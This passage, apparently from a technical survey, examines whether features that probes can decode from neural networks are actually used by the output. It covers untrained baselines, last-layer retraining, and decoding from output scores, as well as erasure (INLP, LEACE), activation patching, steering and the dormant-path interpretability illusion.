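| Pretrained | Varied | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Pretrained | Constant | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| Random | Varied | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
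| Random | Constant | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

Probe accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points when a property was made useless for the task, but it fell by 10 to 20 points when the model started from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones. Much of what the probes found therefore came from the word vectors' pretraining.

The automatic tense labels agreed with the standard ones for only 89% of sentences, so the control probably left in some pairs in the wrong tense. Training also does not penalize a network for keeping a property that is held constant. The experiment shows that useless information can persist, but not that training on the task creates it.

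In a second test, the useless property varied during training. A network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c, with accuracy well above chance. When they varied the size of the representation from 10 to 600 units, smaller representations gave lower probe accuracy but about the same accuracy on the main task. Smaller representations may therefore keep less of the information that the task does not require.

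Probing an untrained network helps to show where such information comes from. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks to recognize the shape, texture or colour of an object while the other two properties varied independently. Linear probes could already predict all three properties from the upper layers of the untrained networks, and could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet.

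Training made the property that the network had to recognize easier to decode, unless the probe's accuracy was already at its maximum. It made the irrelevant properties harder to decode, but the probe's accuracy on them was still above chance. So if a shape classifier's layers still encode colour, that information may be left over from the random initial weights rather than learned.

Training can make a useful property harder to decode if another property makes it unnecessary. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet after training. Shape was much less decodable, and in two layers it was harder to decode than before training. The networks tended to favour whichever property had been easier to decode at the start.

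*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows how training on other outputs can weaken an unused feature. Its small networks had learned to suppress one output, B, while their hidden layers still encoded it. When training continued on the 15 other outputs, the average length of the weight vector that carried B into the hidden layer fell to 0.0025. When B was always zero in the input, it stayed at 0.2000. The unused feature evidently faded because its activity affected the other outputs. After the feature faded, linear probes did worse, but nonlinear probes could still recover B from noise-free inputs.

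In bracket matching, the useful variable is known exactly. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings such as ([{}]). Predicting a closing bracket requires identifying the most recently opened bracket that is still open, but not counting how many are open (the depth). On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values, yet removing the directions that the probe used did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking attention to a random one.

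Even here, the evidence that the output does not use the labels is incomplete. Sharma and colleagues intervened on the calculation that directs attention and found that the decoded directions for depth and distance contributed to it. The model probably uses some of this information to find the matching bracket, although it can still find it without the directions that the probes identified.

### Retraining only the last layer

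A feature can also have little influence on the output because the last layer gives it too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this on data with misleading shortcuts. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but the background (water or land) matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Networks trained on it often misclassify the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land.

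Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks in the usual way, then replaced the last layer with a new linear classifier and froze the other layers. They trained the classifier on held-out data with equal numbers of examples of each combination of label and shortcut. The table shows each network's accuracy on the combination where it was least accurate.

| Dataset and task | Shortcut | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
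|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA, hair colour | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, relation between sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments, toxicity | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Since the other layers didn't change, they must already have encoded enough information for the better answers. However, average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in the training data, fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points.

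On Waterbirds, however, the original output did use the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network only on images whose background matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on images of birds against a plain grey background. They found that each class score was roughly the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background. If the bird adds 2 points to the right class and the background adds 3 to the wrong one, the network misclassifies the image even though its output uses both.

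In another experiment, a feature came closer to having no influence on the output. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, and the bottom picture determined the label. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0% on images whose halves were chosen independently, so they were relying on the digit. Yet with a new last layer, the networks could often classify the bottom picture.

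Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned anything about the bottom half by training other networks on the top halves alone, then fitting a new last layer to the full task. This baseline reached 92.5% when the bottom half was a 7 or 9, 92.1% when it was a coat or dress, and 61.4% when it was a car or truck. The networks trained on both halves clearly beat it only for the 7s and 9s, reaching about 99%. For clothing and vehicles, they performed about as well as the baseline, so there is no evidence that they had learned new features for those pictures. But when 1% or 5% of the training images had mismatched halves, the networks trained on both halves beat the baseline for all three kinds of picture.

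Pretraining raises the same problem on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds and CelebA networks in the table both started from weights trained on ImageNet. Fitting a new last layer to those weights, without training the other layers on Waterbirds, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. Without pretraining, retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. CelebA provides better evidence that the network learned useful features from the dataset, because retraining the last layer reached 85.0% without pretraining, compared with 73.1% for the ImageNet weights alone.

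Some results could also occur even if the hidden layers had learned nothing. On coloured digits whose colour always predicted the label in training, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%. But Nam and colleagues showed on MNIST that a new last layer can classify most digits even on top of random layers. We would therefore need to compare the coloured-digit result with an untrained baseline before concluding that the hidden layers learned the digits' shapes.

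Later work examined why retraining the last layer helps. Some studies had reported gains even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that ordinary training collapses each class onto a single point dominated by its common examples, but they found little sign of this in training runs of normal length.

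They then varied the ratio of rare to common combinations from 0.05 to 1 in both stages of training. Retraining the last layer helped substantially only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. A last layer retrained on unbalanced data can therefore leave a feature unused even though the hidden layers encode it, so unsuccessful retraining doesn't show that the feature is absent.

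The part of the network that researchers retrain matters too. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) also retrains the part of an image network that combines features from different areas of the picture. It finds that such retraining complements methods that improve the features themselves, since it can only make better use of the features the frozen layers provide.

### Hidden states and output scores

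Probes sometimes predict the right answer from a model's hidden layers when the model itself gives a wrong one. The information the probe uses may still reach the output, because a language model computes a score for every possible next token and its chosen answer shows only which score was highest.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, separate the two steps. Let Z be the correct answer, R the final hidden state, S the scores of the candidate answers and Ẑ the candidate with the highest score. Since the model computes S from R, and Ẑ from S,

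H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Z. The difference between the first two terms is the information missing from the scores. The difference between the last two is the information lost by keeping only the winner.

In one counterexample, the correct answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the hidden state Z equals the correct answer. The output layer gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. Since Z − 2 is always negative, the model always predicts 0 and is right only half the time, even though the correct answer can be read directly from Z.

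| Correct answer | Hidden state | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever the correct answer is 1. A probe on the hidden state gets all of these cases right. Yet the model's scores contain just as much information about the correct answer as the hidden state does, because the score for 1 is −1 when the correct answer is 1 and −2 when it isn't.

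Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore propose training one decoder on the hidden state and another on the scores, using the same examples. They would then compare the decoders' losses on new examples with a differently worded prompt, and separately on the examples the model gets wrong. If the hidden-state decoder does reliably better, information may have been lost between the hidden state and the scores, or that decoder may have learned better than the other.

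In a test on Pythia-1.4B, each prompt listed six pairs of words, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the pairs. On the fully trained model's 193 errors, the score decoder's loss minus the hidden-state decoder's loss was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. Decoding from the hidden state therefore had no detectable advantage over decoding from the scores.

This is weak evidence that the scores retain everything, because neither decoder did much better than guessing. On those errors, the hidden-state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%, while guessing among the six listed answers would be right 16.7% of the time. In a separate test of the same model, a probe on a layer chosen in advance was right on 95.3% of errors. Either the two decoders had too little training data, with 20 examples per answer, or the final hidden state was much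 harder to decode than that layer.

Another of their tests more clearly supports checking the scores. Six models had to track a variable's value through a Python program. When the models predicted the wrong value, probes recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as chance, but never did better than the models' own scores.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about an image remains in the scores. They asked three vision-language models questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" and requested a one-word answer. They then used linear probes to predict the object's properties from the hidden states or from the scores of the most likely tokens. The table shows balanced accuracy for LLaVA-7B on computer-generated scenes.

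| Input to the probe | Colour | Shape | Material | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Best hidden layer | 81% | 100% | 80% | 85% |
| Top 2 scores (yes and no) | 14% | 34% | 52% | 55% |
| Top 30–40 scores | 78% | 86% | 67% | 70% |
| Top 500–600 scores | 81% | 100% | 74% | 83% |

A probe can predict little about the object from the two scores that decide the answer, but it can predict nearly as much from a few hundred scores as from the best hidden layer. This includes properties that the question didn't mention, such as the material of a sphere described only as blue. Results were similar in a test with photographs, where probes on Qwen3-VL-8B predicted whether a photograph contained a person, although no question was about people. Their accuracy was 94% from the hidden states, 92% from about 500 scores and 50% (chance) from the top two scores.

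Whether a label is "unused" can depend on what counts as the output. The sphere's material barely affects whether the model answers yes or no, but it can be decoded from the full list of scores. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that training a second model to imitate all the scores can pass on information unrelated to the answer.

### What a probe can still establish

Defenders of probes can reply that an unused label may still be available for retraining or for another task, and Ravichander and colleagues accept this. If someone plans to reuse a network's representations, it helps to know what they contain, however it got there. Last-layer retraining is a direct example, because the new last layer is itself a linear probe for the task's label.

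When a probe predicts a label from a layer's activations, a new readout of the layer could probably do the same on similar data. The probe's accuracy is also evidence that the layer learned this information in training, but only if it is higher than for the same layer with random or pretrained weights. It does not show that the existing output relies on the label. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, who concluded that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task.

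A probe fitted to one checkpoint may fail on the next. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe fitted before this training fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. Part of the first probe's decline therefore came from a mismatch with the changed representation rather than from the label becoming harder to decode.

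A new readout may also achieve only part of the improvement possible with full retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on images whose shape suggested one object and whose texture suggested another. The network's answer matched the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

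## Changing a representation to test whether the output relies on it

To test whether the output relies on a feature, researchers change a layer's activations while the network runs, keep the weights fixed, and compare the outputs. The table describes three common interventions.

| Intervention | Procedure | What a change in output shows | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing | Remove the part of the activations that predicts a label | The output depended on something in that part | Remove the same number of random directions |
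| Patching | Run the network on one input, with some activations copied from a run on another | The output depends on some difference between the copied activations and the originals | Copy from a different input with the same label |
| Steering | Add a fixed vector to the activations | The output can respond to that direction | Add a random vector of the same length |

Steering is the weakest test of reliance, because the output may respond to a direction along which the activations never normally vary.

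### Erasing a feature

An early method, iterative nullspace projection, has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the layer's activations.
2. Remove the part of every activation vector that lies along the probe's weight vectors.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probe hardly beats always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations through the rest of the network and measure the output.

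For a weight vector w of length 1, step 2 replaces h with h − (w · h)w. If h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w · h is 2 and the new vector is (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to w.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method to compare probe accuracy with the effect of removing a property. They gave BERT all the words of the text as input, erased six properties from its last layer, and measured how often it still predicted each word correctly. Before erasure, it was right 94% of the time.

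| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
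| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, but erasing the boundaries didn't make word prediction worse. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by about 4. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because erasing them removed 738 of the layer's 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones hurt word prediction nearly as much.

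As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased label back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

The results changed when BERT had to predict a hidden word, as in its original training. In this setting, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. Erasing part-of-speech information mainly affected small grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns.

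Erasing many directions is often unnecessary. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change that leaves the activations uncorrelated with the label. When researchers know each example's label z, the formula is

x′ = x − Σ_xz Σ_zz⁺ (z − average z),

where Σ_xz holds the covariances between activations and label, and Σ_zz⁺ is the (pseudo)inverse of the label's own covariance matrix. Suppose indoor photographs have an average activation of (3, 1), outdoor ones have (1, 1), and both are equally common. The formula subtracts 1 from the first activation of every indoor photograph and adds 1 for every outdoor one, so both averages become (2, 1). With 12 parts of speech it changes at most 11 directions, whereas the iterative method removed 264. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reproduced the overall pattern of the BERT results and argues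 that LEACE should make such tests clearer, because it removes the target more precisely.

After LEACE erasure, no linear probe can predict the label better than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover it. For instance, if the label is the product of two neurons that are each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, LEACE changes nothing, because the label is uncorrelated with either neuron. The network may therefore still rely on a nonlinear form of the feature even if its output stays the same after linear erasure.

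### Replacing activations with those from another input

In patching, researchers choose two inputs, a source and a target, that differ in the feature of interest. They run the network on the source and save its activations, then run it on the target and replace some of the activations with the saved ones. If the output moves towards the source's output, the copied activations contain something that affects the output.

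Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, patched a vision transformer that counted black shapes with 100% accuracy. The network represents each square of the image as its own vector, called a token, and makes its prediction from one extra token, CLS. In the main example, one image contained objects A and B and the other contained only A.

Copying B's token into the image without B changed the count from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. Copying A's token had the same effect in the middle layers. Since A looks the same in both images, its token must contain information about the rest of the image by then. Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the count from single tokens.

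| Token | Layers | Could a probe decode the count? | Did patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in both images | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object in both images | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

They report the same pattern across 20 pairs of images. However, the probes were scored on the exact count from 1 to 10, while a patch succeeded if it made 2 more likely than 1. A token that encodes only "there are other objects" could therefore produce a successful patch even if a probe couldn't recover the exact count from it. Another of their examples fits this explanation, because copying the token of a lone rectangle from an image with three objects raised the count from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

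The result for object tokens in the final layers partly follows from the design, since no other token can affect the answer after the last block if the classifier uses only the CLS token. To explain the result for CLS in the middle layers, Huang and Chang suggest that later layers were still adding information from the object tokens. Patching CLS alone leaves those tokens unchanged, so the network could correct the copied count. Patching CLS and the object tokens together would test this.

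### Adding a direction

Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. Researchers often calculate v by subtracting the average activation on one set of inputs from the average on another. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that steering's effect can vary greatly with the concept, prompt wording, dataset and layer. Steering can also remove a concept. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this kind of removal is a special case of LEACE when the activations are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1.

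*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering with decoding on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six language models. Each steering vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. To decode the answer, Nadaf applied the model's output layer to the activations of each earlier layer in the unsteered model, a method called the logit lens. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%, and decoding counted as successful if the right token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in over 10% of cases.

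| | Steering succeeded | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens found the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens did not | 10 | 1 |

*Number of combinations of task and model, out of 72.*

In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced the right capital up to 88.0% of the time, while the logit lens decoded it at most 5.6% of the time. The same steering vector works for every country, so it can't contain the answer. Nadaf concludes that it encodes an instruction, such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out. The logit lens failed to decode the answer, but a probe for the task itself might have succeeded.

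The scoring may also explain part of the gap. Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next few tokens (five for capitals), while the logit lens was applied only to the next token. Even after steering, the lens showed the right capital at most 7.8% of the time, so the model may often have written something else first.

A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases where only steering had succeeded. Three of the other five involved naming an object's colour. There are so few colours that probes trained on shuffled labels still had the right one in their top ten at least 88% of the time, so the test could hardly have detected real information about colour. That leaves two cases where the answer may have been undecodable.

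### Separating a probe's direction into features

A probe's direction can affect the output even if most of the features it weights heavily do not. *Decodability is Not Causality* examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model followed an instruction to answer factual questions falsely. A sparse autoencoder splits the probe's score into contributions from single features:

w · h ≈ Σ_i f_i (w · d_i),

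where f_i is the activity of feature i and d_i is its direction. The paper ranked the features by the size of w · d_i, their alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to them. The top 100 features on the two lists had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

Removing the whole probe direction from layer 20 changed 18.1% of the model's answers. The next table shows the effect of removing 16 features at a time.

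| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and activity | 17.6% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Alignment alone is misleading because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 1 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 adds 1.5. The size of the intervention doesn't explain the difference, since removing the best-aligned features shortened the activation vector more than twice as much as removing those high on both lists.

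In a test on 800 statements, setting the features high on both lists to zero changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. These changes do not show that the model was using the truth of each statement. The features may usually add a constant push towards "True", which setting them to zero would remove whether or not the statement is true. Setting each feature to its average activity instead would keep that push and remove only the differences between statements.

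### Two mismatches in multimodal models

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* tested whether models trained on images rely on a visual direction when they answer text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, it subtracted the average vector for image tokens from the average for text tokens and removed the resulting direction from the activations. Removing this direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on following instructions for moving around a grid, but raised accuracy by 5.6 points on evaluating logical expressions.

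In Chameleon, the tasks were decodable at every layer, but removal mattered most at layer 5. Even a probe limited to the visual direction averaged 98.2% accuracy in layers 7 to 15, so decodability didn't identify the layers where removal mattered.

BAGEL is a model with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. At layer 27, a probe on the direction from the understanding pathway could tell the spatial and logical tasks apart with 72.9% accuracy, well above random directions. But removing that direction did not selectively harm the spatial task. Removing 16 directions lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on the spatial task and 32.3 points on the logical one.

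The paper adds a third case, Qwen3-VL-8B, where a probe using the direction with a strong effect on the output distinguished the tasks with only 54.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. This comparison is weaker because the probe was tested on the navigation and logic tasks, while the strong effect was on questions about coloured objects. Removing the direction hardly affected navigation.

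In Chameleon, removing the visual direction from layers 0 to 7 reduced accuracy on the spatial task by 15.2 points more than on the logical task. Removing random directions, with the size of the change matched for each activation vector, reduced spatial accuracy by 1.9 points less than logical accuracy on average, so the size of the change doesn't explain the result. But both tasks have two possible answers, and in a related test Chameleon's accuracy was only 41.2% and 38.8% before any intervention, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of its errors may have been invalid answers, so the drop could partly reflect a change in how the model answers instead of worse spatial reasoning.

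### Unusual activations, correlated features and backup routes

An intervention can produce activations that no real input would produce. Suppose two neurons, b and c, always have the same value, either 1 or −1, and a later neuron computes ReLU(b − c − 1). This neuron outputs 0 on every real input. But if an intervention changes b from −1 to 1 while c stays at −1, the neuron outputs 1 and may change the network's output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such routes to the output hidden pathways.

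One can measure how far the altered activations are from normal ones, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this distance also rises for harmless changes that later layers ignore. One can also vary the strength of the intervention. A sudden jump in the effect suggests that the intervention may be breaking the model instead of removing one feature. For example, in Liquid, another of the multimodal models, removing 50% of the visual direction in layers 21 to 27 gave a difference of 5.6 points between the tasks, removing 55% gave 40.0 points, and removing all of it damaged both tasks.

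Erasing one feature also damages any feature correlated with it. If a second feature has the same variance as the label and a correlation of 0.6 with it, erasing the label with LEACE removes 0.6² = 36% of that feature's variance. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) also found that a related method noticeably degraded other concepts when it erased an object or style. Researchers can check for this damage by training probes for related features before and after the intervention.

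The test can also miss a feature that the network relies on, if the network has another way to obtain it. Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, then trained new probes on the later layers, with all the words in the input. When they erased it from any of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only 5.7 to 12.7 points of accuracy. The later layers had evidently recovered much of the information from what remained. Erasing it again at every later layer makes the test stronger but also removes more of the other information.

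### The dormant-path problem

Patching a single direction can change the output even when neither of the two neurons it combines normally carries the signal from input to output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron varies with x but isn't connected to the output, while the second is connected but always 0. The table shows the result of patching from the input 3 into the input 1.

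| Patched part | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The two inputs differ by 2 in the first neuron. Patching along the diagonal adds half that difference to each of the first two neurons, so the second takes the value 1, which it never has on that input. The patch gives the same output as patching the third neuron, which normally carries the signal.

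Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the feature was the order in which their names appeared. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect on the output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference disappeared.

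| Patched part | Feedforward part of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching everything in the feedforward part slightly helped the model, while patching one direction greatly harmed it. Most of that effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output. In the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds, most of the effect remained after the same removal, which supports the view that the direction there carries the order of the names.

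Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the observed cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The toy network can't settle the dispute because its division into neurons is arbitrary. Makelov and colleagues themselves show that rotating the hidden layer makes the supposedly false direction take the role of the true one. They argue that a real transformer is different because such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

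Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching all the activations at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose the output is a + b, and patching changes a by 3 and b by −1. Patching both then changes the output by 2, but patching a alone changes it by 3. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole without isolating the feature better, because the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

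Training the direction to maximize its effect favours such parts. In one example on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned with the usual DAS objective had three times the effect of patching the whole state just before the output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole state's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models. Even the learned direction in GPT-2's residual stream exceeds the whole state's effect by about 17 points. This excess does not mean the direction is misleading, but the larger effect is not additional evidence for it.

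### Finding when reliance appears

Researchers can test whether training produced the output's reliance on a representation by repeating the intervention on the untrained network and on saved checkpoints, since intervening on the trained network alone doesn't show this. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) tested steering on checkpoints of the Crystal language model. Concepts such as anger became steerable only in the later stages of training, and the timing varied widely between concepts. Steerability also appeared separately from the model's ability to express an emotion when prompted.

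Each checkpoint needs its own probe or steering direction. The effect should be measured as a change in output scores rather than accuracy, because an untrained network already answers at chance and its accuracy can hardly fall. The numbers below are invented to show how the results might look.

| Checkpoint | Probe accuracy | Change in scores, feature erased | Change in scores, random directions erased |
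|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Early | 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Late | 91% | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Here the label was partly decodable before training and became more decodable early on, but the output began to rely on this information only later. This might be because a later layer had just begun to use the feature, since the output can come to rely more on a layer even if that layer doesn't change.

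To test reliance on what the layer itself learned, one can run the layer's current input through its initial weights and patch only the feature's direction v:

h_patched = h + (v · (h₀ − h))v,

where h₀ is the activation vector from the initial weights. If the output is 3b and training raised b from 0.2 to 1 for the same input, the patch lowers the output from 3 to 0.6. If the layer's weights never changed, h₀ equals h and the patch has no effect. This amounts to resetting the layer's weights for one feature only. Because it patches a single direction, it can also activate a dormant path, so researchers should compare it with a reset of the whole layer.

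*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* removes the same direction from multimodal and text-only models to approximate a comparison of one model before and after multimodal training. Removing Chameleon's visual direction lowered navigation accuracy by 27.2 points in Chameleon but only 2.0 in LLaMA-7B, and the paper concludes that multimodal training introduced the reliance. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, not from LLaMA's weights, so the direction may not correspond to anything in LLaMA. Qwen2.5-VL allows a better comparison because its training started from a text-only Qwen2.5 model. Removing its visual direction from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B reduced performance on the spatial task by 18.5 points more than on the control task, so some of the reliance existed before the model learned from images.
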